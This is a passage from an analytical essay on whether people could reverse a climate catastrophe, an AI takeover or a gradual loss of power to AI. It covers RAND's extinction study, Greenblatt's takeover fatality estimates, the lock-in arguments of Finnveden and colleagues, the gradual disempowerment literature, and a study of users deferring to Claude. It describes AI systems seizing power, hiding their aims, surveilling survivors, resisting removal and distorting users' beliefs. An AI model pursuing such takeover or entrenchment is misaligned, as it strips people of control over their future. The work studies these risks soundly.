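Nordhaus also tried to produce a catastrophe, which he defined as world consumption per person falling to half its current level or less, in his own model. He needed three things at once: a climate sensitivity of 10 °C, severe damage that set in abruptly at 3 °C of warming, and no attempt to prevent the catastrophe. Even with these extreme settings, people had 80 years to cut emissions to zero and avoid it.

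Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that waiting to learn more would make sense if the climate recovered quickly. Sulphur dioxide and soot leave the air soon after people stop emitting them, but by the estimates he cites, about 70% of added carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere after 10 years, 35% after a century, 20% after a thousand years and 5% after a hundred thousand. The oceans also absorb heat slowly, so the full effect of past emissions takes a long time to appear. Weitzman adds that if climate sensitivity is high, temperatures take longer to reach any given share of their final level. So in the worst case, it is also hardest to judge from early warming how much is still to come.

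He doubted that people would read the signals correctly, that governments could shut down emissions quickly, and that anyone would find a practical way to remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. He made a partial exception for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which might lower temperatures fast but carries extreme risks. He thought that relying on a later correction was closer to an article of faith than to science. He considered the chance of being too late uncomfortably high, but he did not claim that correction would fail, and he called the question open.

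Much of the disagreement comes down to three lengths of time. People can correct course if

time to recognise the danger + time to stop it < time until it is too late.

Suppose that Nordhaus's 80 years are right, that people need 30 years to be sure of the danger, and that ending emissions takes another 40. They succeed with ten years to spare. If the slow warming of the oceans delays recognition by 20 years, they are ten years too late. The delay between emissions and warming affects how long people take to recognise the danger, and the speed at which they can replace power stations, vehicles and factories affects how long they take to end emissions. The time available, here 80 years, depends on how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and on whether warming sets off further releases, for example of methane from thawing soils. A workable way to remove carbon dioxide would lengthen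 it.

The 80-year figure is the weakest in this comparison because it comes from one model, and Weitzman's complaint is that such models leave out poorly understood processes. Still, it is a reason to think that people would have decades to respond even in some very bad cases. Both economists listed runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes. A sudden AI takeover would be more like the strangelets, while a slow loss of human influence would be more like climate change, since people could notice it over a long period and might still fail to act.

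### The value of keeping options open

If people will know more later, it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep a choice open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for projects that permanently destroy a natural environment.

Take a project with invented numbers. It pays 2 in its first year and 10 afterwards. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it will later cause harm of 40, and after the first year everyone finds out whether it will. There are three ways to go about it:

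- Begin now, with no way to stop. The project is worth 2 + 10 − (¼ × 40) = 2.
- Wait a year, then begin only if it is safe. This gives up the first-year payment, and the project goes ahead in three cases out of four, so it is worth ¾ × 10 = 7.5.
- Begin now, but stop before the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. This is worth 2 + (¾ × 10) = 9.5.

Someone who compared only the irreversible project's expected benefits and costs would approve it, because its expected net benefit, 2, is positive. But waiting a year is worth 5.5 more, even though it means giving up a guaranteed payment, and being able to stop is worth 7.5 more.

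The third plan depends on being able to stop. If an attempt to stop succeeds with probability *q*, the plan is worth 2 + 7.5*q*, which beats waiting only if *q* is above about 73%. If the harm were 400 instead of 40, *q* would have to be above about 98%, and if it were 4,000, above 99.8%. A developer who says "we can always switch it off" therefore makes a much stronger claim when the possible harm is a catastrophe than when it is a factory fault.

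Waiting doesn't help if the only way to find out about the harm is to run the project. Starting after a year's delay is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, and the delay loses the first-year payment of 2. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody can act on the news when it comes, for example because a competitor has already begun the same irreversible project.

Climate change meets the first condition in part. Scientists can learn about climate sensitivity from ice cores, satellites and better models without further emissions, and Reason reports that the climate researcher James Annan questioned whether Weitzman's uncertainty was more than present ignorance, which research could reduce. But some of the evidence comes only from the warming itself, and by then much of the carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere to stay. Spending to avoid emissions can be irreversible too. The money spent on a wind farm can't be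 recovered if the farm turns out to be unnecessary, which is some reason to wait before building it. The strength of that reason depends on how bad the mistake would be, and building an unneeded wind farm is a far smaller mistake than making a region uninhabitable.

A pause in AI development helps if researchers can use it to learn how a more powerful system would behave before anyone builds one. If they can learn this only by building the system, their ability to adapt depends on whether they can still stop it once they know.

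## Could survivors of an AI takeover regain control?

An attempt to stop a dangerous AI system may come too late to prevent a takeover. People could then regain control only if some of them survived and had a way to remove the AI systems from power. The debate about what would follow a takeover has mostly been about whether people would survive, but survivors might have no way to remove the AI systems.

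### Whether anyone would survive

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted nothing short of the end of the species. They looked at three means:

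- Nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- Diseases. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thinks a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.
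- Warming. More carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave no habitable place on Earth.

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios he considers could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim for human extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, and get people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also need to keep operating without people, because it would still have to kill the last survivors after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people highly value its benefits, and instead recommends measures such as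 reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving disease surveillance.

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI system could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. One reader complained that the reply gave no concrete example of how an AI system would do this, and that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone.

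The reader is right about what RAND set out to study, but the reply matters more for the survivors of a takeover. A system that already ruled the world would control the weapons and factories and have no need for secrecy. If it could also run them without people, only the first of Vermeer's four requirements would remain, the goal of killing everyone. A remote island may protect people from a sudden attack, but not from a system that could spend centuries looking for them.

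Survival after a takeover would depend on the goals of the AI systems in power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he would expect about half of all living people to die if AI systems seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt estimates that most of the risk of extinction (15 percentage points) comes from industry. AI systems that built factories as fast as they could might boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials, killing people as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually gain, so even a very slight preference for doing so could save them. Such a preference might come from training,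 or from a hope of trading with aliens who care about humans. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it exists, and a 20% chance that something would stop it from being enough, such as a race between AI systems in which none could risk the delay. That leaves about a 70% chance that the preference exists and is enough. The violence of the takeover adds about 5 points to the risk of extinction, and AI systems that actively want to kill people add about 4.

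A reader who shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little at only 10–15%. Replacing the 85% with that figure lowers the 70% to 8–12%. The 85% and the 10–15% are both guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built yet. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about deaths shouldn't change people's actions much, partly because the survivors would be disempowered in any case.

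It would also matter how much trouble the survivors could cause. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building a rival AI system, and asks: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" However, the research group AI Impacts points out that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. People currently run the power stations, mines and chip factories it would need.

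These two arguments suggest that survivors might be in one of two positions. They could withhold their labour if the AI systems still needed it, but if the systems had spared them because they posed no threat, they would have no means of forcing concessions. The people who might have taken power back, those who were dangerous to the AI systems but of no use to them, would be the least likely to survive.

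### Recovery with the cause still present

After most disasters, the cause goes away. The soot from a nuclear war would fall out of the sky within years, and a pandemic fades as it runs out of people to infect. Neither reacts to what the survivors do. Survivors can save seed, reopen a mine or write down how to make antibiotics, and each step makes the next one easier, so a few thousand people might be enough to start again.

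After an AI takeover, the AI systems responsible would still exist and could respond to survivors' attempts to regain control. A village might grow potatoes for centuries without threatening those systems. But to challenge them, it would probably need its own computers and weapons, which would require factories, electricity and supplies from far away. These are all hard to hide, and the AI systems would have more reason to stop the survivors as the survivors got closer to regaining power.

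Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that helps to separate survival from recovery. They write the probability that a catastrophe happens and leads to an existential outcome as

P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

where *Q* is the chance that people then avoid all three of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Because people have to avoid all three, *Q* cannot be larger than the chance of avoiding any one of them. Suppose that after a nuclear war people have a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of keeping or rebuilding a working civilisation, and a 95% chance of keeping or regaining power over their future. *Q* is then at most 80%. After an AI takeover, the chance of avoiding extinction might be 75%, as Greenblatt estimates. But if the chance of regaining power is only 2%, *Q* is at most 2%.

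With these invented numbers, food stores and shelters that raised the chance of survival from 75% to 95% would save many lives, which is reason enough to build them. But they would barely change *Q* unless the people in the shelters could also counter the AI systems outside.

### Coping and steering

People who live under rulers they did not choose can cope by adjusting their own lives, or they can try to change who rules. Under the German occupation, many Dutch people coped by hiding their radios, growing vegetables and forging ration cards. But coping did not save most of the country's Jews, because the occupiers had decided to murder them.

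People under AI rule might still adapt to many ordinary harms. In a drought, a village could dig a deeper well, provided the rulers had no use for the water. But if the AI systems decided to cover the farmland with solar panels, the villagers could move away or eat less, but they could not stop the plan. A society can respond collectively to a harm that comes from its rulers only if its people have some control over its direction.

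People could steer without a revolution. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that a government could be impossible to overthrow and still let its population change the system by voting. If AI systems enforced a constitution that allowed this and reliably obeyed the results, people could steer even though they would lose any war against the systems. If the systems obeyed only the results that suited their goals, people could not steer by voting and would have to cope with whatever the systems allowed.

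### What has ended human regimes

Human regimes have often claimed to be permanent, and so far they have been wrong. Finnveden and colleagues examine why, and whether the same causes would end a regime run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They conclude that an institution with such AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years if it began with unchallenged military and economic power.

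They have in mind an institution that people set up deliberately, with AI systems that reliably share its goals. They decline to discuss whether the world would be equally stable after a takeover by AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, so we need to check how well each of their arguments applies to that case.

Human rulers die, and their successors may want something else. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so not aging wouldn't be enough to keep a ruler in power. AI systems can also keep copies of themselves in many places and compare them. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, and the copies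 fail independently, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. An assassin would have to destroy every copy before the remaining ones could replace those already lost.

A ruler's own supporters may also turn on him. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Copies of an AI system that all had the same goal would have no such reason to rebel. But they might not keep the same goal, since they would have to learn new things to act competently, and learning might change what they aim for. Copies could also come into conflict if each cared about its own fate, as copies of a selfish person would. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

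- The institution can often reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it has tested.
- Several copies can judge each important decision separately and then take a vote.
- Copies that have learned little can supervise the ones that have learned a lot.
- If some line of thought keeps changing the systems' values, the institution can forbid it, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

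They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift, but they are less sure of this than of their other arguments. This argument also applies least well to a takeover, because AI systems whose makers failed to give them the intended goals might have the same trouble with their own successors. Even so, a split among the AI systems would not necessarily help people. The Romanian soldiers who changed sides joined other Romanians, whereas a rebel AI system might have no interest in people.

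Human rulers depend on workers. In 1978 and 1979, strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the Shah. An AI system that took power in today's economy would have a similar weakness, since people still operate and repair most of what it would need. They could refuse to work or sabotage the machines, though the system might keep things running by paying or threatening enough of them. Once robots did all the necessary work, strikes would be useless. Survivors could then hurt the system only by attacking it, and it could watch for attacks.

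Watching everyone would be expensive at first. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting eight chips that together could probably match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one such AI system for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. But they also report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the cost to between about $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year. They also expect AI systems to far outnumber people, and they doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone all the time. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space.

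Many regimes fall to outsiders. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and with it the occupation of the Netherlands. The Dutch case shows how few deaths a conquest may require, but also that a conquered people can regain their freedom if someone elsewhere is strong enough to help. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without a war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If AI systems ruled the whole world, there would be no such countries. Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilisations the main exception, but the best models they know of suggest that contact is probably billions of years away.

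Natural disasters would give survivors little hope either. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power if a volcanic eruption darkened the sky for years, and its machines could not catch a disease. A disaster that destroyed computers worldwide would probably kill most people first. Finnveden and colleagues are more uncertain about computer security, because a single attack might cause failures everywhere if power were very centralised. This may be the most promising weakness for survivors, but they could exploit it only if the AIs had left them with computers and programming skills.

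### If the AI systems fought each other

Several AI systems might share power after a takeover and then compete for it. Rivals sometimes need allies, and Greenblatt mentions that AI systems might spare people for a while to keep them as allies. But allies don't always share power after their side wins. The Spanish overthrew the Aztec empire with the help of native allies, who then came under Spanish rule.

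Competition between AIs could also make things worse. In Greenblatt's account, each failed attempt to take over could kill many people, and an industrial race would make sparing the rest a greater disadvantage. People would not gain power merely because the AIs ruling them disagreed, just as chimpanzees gain no influence when humans compete and fight wars.

People would do better if the competing AI systems needed something from them, such as labour, and if people could hold the systems to their promises. Both conditions are more likely before a takeover is complete, when AI systems that could not yet win a fight might prefer to trade with people and keep their agreements. This suggests that competition could help prevent a takeover, but gives less reason to expect it to undo one.

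### If the rulers were kind

Permanent rule by AI systems would not have to be cruel, and people might be healthier, richer and more peaceful under it than they are now. Someone who cares only about how well people live might welcome that, but someone who values self-government for its own sake would consider its loss very bad even if people lived comfortably. Carlsmith's claim that such rule would still be an existential catastrophe is a separate premise of his argument, so one can accept everything he says about how AI systems might gain power and still doubt that the result would be a disaster.

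Kind AI rulers could also do much of people's adapting for them. They might build sea walls and cure diseases sooner and better than people would have. But people would have no remedy if the rulers were wrong about what was good for them, or if the rulers' goals changed a century later. Everyone's contentment wouldn't prove that things had gone well, either. Greenblatt mentions a possible outcome in which AI systems rewire people's brains to make them approve of the AI, and he counts this as death.

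If AI systems gave power back whenever people asked, it would be doubtful whether a takeover had happened. The case is harder if they give power back only when they agree that this is wise. People might then get what they ask for most of the time, as a child does with sensible parents, but unlike the child, they would never become independent.

### How long the rule could last

Nobody can observe that a loss of power is permanent. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history because of AI, wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was among the weakest points of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Sienicki and Sienicki add that people's failure to recover by some date does not prove that they never will. One also needs evidence about why they would remain unable to recover.

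The absence of outside rivals and of any need for human labour is evidence that survivors couldn't regain control, but it doesn't make that certain. Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, doesn't require certainty. They call a feature of the future locked in when far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance of happening than before. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid change by stagnating. They are less sure about trillions of years, which would require space travel and might bring encounters with aliens.

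Small yearly risks add up over long periods. If AI rule had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. On these numbers, predicting that AI rule would be permanent looks very bold.

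But the yearly risk of the rule ending would not have to stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to become more stable. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the rule has about a 13% chance of never ending. It has a 63% chance of ending in the first century and a 23% chance of ending later.

So any good chance survivors had would probably come early, when the AI systems were most likely to need human workers and had had the least time to secure their rule. Even then, another AI system might take power when that rule ended. And if people regained control only after 300 years, everyone alive at the takeover, and about ten generations after them, would have had no more power to adapt than if the rule had been permanent.

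## Can a gradual loss of human power be noticed and reversed?

If people lost power slowly, they would still hold some of it for years and could use it to stop the process, whereas survivors of a takeover would have to win back power they had already lost. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described such a slow loss in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, which is often not quite what they want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by making crimes harder to report. He also feared that systems that try to expand their own influence would come to dominate and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

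*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could permanently lose power even if no AI system tried to take it.

### How institutions could stop serving people

According to Kulveit and his co-authors, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whoever wins the next election. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

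In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. If AI can do a job better and more cheaply than a person, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't, so managers replace people even if they would rather not. Households then earn less and buy less, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Students also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer qualified people and another reason to automate. People might still be richer than ever for a while, even as their share of a growing economy shrinks. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

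Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce and pass on ideas themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

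States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police officers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. To compete, even autocrats have had to educate their workers, and Kulveit et al. consider this a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies two generations later. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems ran the police, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

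Each loss of human power can speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier. Trying to fix one loss can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to starve, but people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and his co-authors call this shifting the burden.

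This account describes the direction of change but not its speed, and a gradual loss of power could still be fast. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in the account, estimates a 40% chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal estimate, and many researchers would give a much lower one.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls dangers of this kind accumulative, rather than decisive like a sudden takeover. Smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The process Kulveit and his co-authors describe doesn't require a triggering event. In both accounts people can endure the early harms, so, as in Burton's ozone example, dealing with those harms might lower the risk of an existential catastrophe.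 But some of that adaptation, such as paying people who have lost their jobs, could shift the burden and deepen their dependence.

### Whether a slow process leaves enough time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that people could study a gradual loss of power as it happens and, with help from powerful AI, respond much better than they could today. An AI takeover or coup, by contrast, may not become apparent until it is too late, and the AI systems or people behind it will resist any response. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to fix the problem. Davidson concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

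People can reverse a gradual loss of power only if they notice it, want to stop it and are still able to. The usual statistics may not help them notice. In a simplified model that Kulveit and his co-authors present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them, so someone who watched only wages would see some of the most reassuring figures just before the collapse.

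Even people who noticed the loss of power might not be able to reverse it. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would at some point have no alternative to the AI systems that ran things, and that those systems could stop any attempt to remove them. By then, he said, "almost all of the people doing anything in the world don't want you to" undo the change, and most of these "people" would be AIs.

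Kulveit doubts that help from AI would solve this. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he points out that the most capable systems will probably belong to a large company or a government. Weaker AI will already have made that institution less dependent on people, so its systems may serve the institution's interests rather than those of the person asking for help. Davidson thinks that AI with goals slightly different from the intended ones would not stay mildly misaligned for long. He expects millions of AI systems to be working on alignment, and they would either correct the remaining errors or be so badly misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary takeover. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI won't do what its owners want, but it doesn't address Kulveit's worry about who the owners are and whether they will still need anyone else.

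### Who would carry out the measures

Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which institutions rely more and more on AI to make decisions. A board, a ministry or an army finds that AI decides faster or better on average, and hands over a little more each year. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Some of the AI's decisions may be much worse than a person's, and people may forget how to make such decisions themselves.

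Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures for avoidance, defence and remedy, but don't claim these would be enough. People or institutions have to carry out each measure, and the loss of power it is meant to address could leave them unable to do so.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy | Legislators and regulators | Experts who can judge the evidence, and independence from the companies |
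| Defence: require a person to oversee certain decisions | The organisation that uses the AI | Staff with the time, knowledge and standing to disagree |
| Defence: audit decisions before anyone acts on them | Internal or outside auditors | A way to check the work without trusting another AI |
| Defence: protect whistleblowers | Courts and employees | Human employees who can see what is going on |
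| Remedy: remove harmful AI decision-makers | A government agency | Legal power, and someone to take over the work |
| Remedy: share reports of incidents | Companies and a body that collects the reports | People who can tell that a decision was harmful |

Regulators can restrict an AI system most easily before institutions depend on it. Bernardi and colleagues compare restricting AI in high-stakes roles to the trials that a new drug must pass before doctors can prescribe it. A regulator can refuse approval fairly easily while hospitals still use the old treatment, but it is much harder to withdraw an AI system that a hospital has used for ten years to assign its beds.

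Human oversight may remain formally in place after it has stopped working. Bernardi and colleagues mention a bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2023, that would stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Such a rule is clear and covers a rare decision that a person can give full attention. But an official who has to approve 400 benefit decisions a day will probably sign whatever the system recommends. Similarly, if records become too complex for human auditors to check unaided, they will turn to AI auditors. Whistleblower protections stop working once an office has no human employees left to report wrongdoing.

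The boldest proposal is that a government agency should "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. An agency could do this to an AI that runs one company if other companies could supply experienced human managers to replace it. It would struggle if nearly all companies had used AI managers for twenty years, or if the agency relied on the same AI system to build its case. So someone has to keep people trained for this work in advance, even though they would seldom do it.

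Bernardi and colleagues also list research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish, even when people can't supervise them. That research could help most when the other measures have weakened. But it changes which systems developers build, so it looks more like prevention than adaptation by Bernardi and colleagues' own definition.

### A closing window

An example with invented numbers shows how delay could make a reversible loss irreversible. Suppose a country has begun to let AI run its public services. To reverse this, it would have to rehire and train staff, rebuild offices and put up with worse service in the meantime. Suppose this would require 100 units of money, skilled people and political support, and the country has 300 units, or 3 times what it needs. Each year, the units available fall by 10% as skilled people retire and voters lose influence, while the units required rise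 by 20% as more services come to depend on AI. The ratio of available to required units is therefore multiplied by 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 each year.

| Year | Capacity | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 270 | 120 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 243 | 144 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 219 | 173 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 197 | 207 | 0.95 |

The ratio drops below 1 after about 3.8 years. From then on, the country has too little capacity to reverse course, although it still has almost two thirds of its original capacity and might not look powerless.

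Suppose people need 3 years to recognise the problem and another 1.5 years to organise the reversal. They are ready after 4.5 years, when the ratio is 0.82, which is too late. If they recognise the problem one year earlier, they are ready after 3.5 years, when the ratio is 1.10, and they just succeed.

Earlier recognition uses more of the window without making it longer. Other changes lengthen it:

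| Change | Ratio drops below 1 after |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 years |
| Capacity stops falling | 6.0 years |
| Starting capacity is twice as large | 6.2 years |
| Capacity falls by 5% a year and cost rises by 10% | 7.5 years |
| Cost stops rising | 10.4 years |

With these numbers, stopping the growth of dependence helps more than doubling the capacity to reverse it. Bernardi and colleagues similarly write that mass unrest after major labour-market disruption would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

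The most doubtful assumption is that people's capacity to reverse the loss falls. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Human deliberation starts to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI, and people get worse at making decisions until they can no longer contest AI's. Davidson's argument suggests the opposite, that people would understand the problem better each year and have better AI to help with it. If capacity and the effort required both grew by 20% a year, their ratio would stay at 3 and the window for reversal would never close. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment could be restated as whether capacity would grow faster or more slowly than the effort required.

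*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, dependence on AI might level off, and reversing it might stop getting harder. But organisations take years to adopt existing technology, so reversal could keep getting harder for some time after the last improvement.

A country that has just missed its chance to reverse a loss of human power might get another if people retrained or if new software made public services easier to run by hand.

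### How far people already defer to AI

The best available evidence on deference comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. They looked for three things:

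- Reality distortion, where the AI might lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion, where a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where a user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending the messages it writes word for word.

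Severe potential for any of the three was rare. Reality distortion was the most common, with severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Severe potential for each of the other two appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

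These figures mostly measure the risk of harm, not harm itself. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following the AI's advice don't always go back and report it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. They also did so more often when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but much less often when they had acted against their values, which many of them regretted. So people seem to notice some of these harms afterward, but not all of them. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings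 could make the problem worse without intending to.

In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though the share stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. People asked about personal matters more often, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Different people may also have started rating conversations.

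The AI's ratings are imprecise. They were within one level of a human rater's in over 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The study also covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same people become more dependent over time. And deferring to AI is not the same as losing power. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

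The study covers individuals, while the argument is mostly about institutions. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but a politician can do that without giving up any decisions. For institutions, Kulveit and his co-authors propose indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A more direct test would be to switch off the AI in a tax office for a week and see whether the staff can still collect taxes.

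### Whether politics could stop the process

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that these corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that the remedies will largely be political, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer at present, because voters far outnumber the owners of AI companies and a legislature can tax the companies or limit what their systems may decide.

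Kulveit replies that people who make such arguments keep moving the problem from one system to another. When he says that people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state will need its citizens less, they point to democratic culture, and when he says that culture may drift, they suggest that economics or politics will correct it. Each answer is sensible by itself, but each relies on a system that needs people, and all three systems are losing that need. This shows that the safeguards could fail together, though not that they will. Kulveit himself says that the links between the systems can carry good influences as well as bad ones. A state that still answers to its voters could protect their incomes, which would help them keep their political influence.

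Countries that live off oil offer some evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, notes that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and so have less incentive to look after their people. It also says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent a good deal on their citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to what Kulveit and his co-authors fear. Norway, however, was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI works like oil, the institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter more than the money. This supports the recommendation in *Position* that governments pass such a tax while they still have reason to.

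Kulveit and his co-authors warn that if some countries limit AI and others don't, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human power, but they think people can still intervene.

History gives some grounds for optimism, because people have often regained power they had lost. Early factory owners in Britain had enormous power over their workers, most of whom could not vote. Over the following century, workers won the right to form unions, limits on working hours, and the vote. One objection is that these workers had leverage because factories needed their labour and armies needed them as soldiers. If AI removes that need, past recoveries are a poor guide to future ones, though they are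 a better guide to the early years of AI adoption, when workers can still put pressure on employers by striking.

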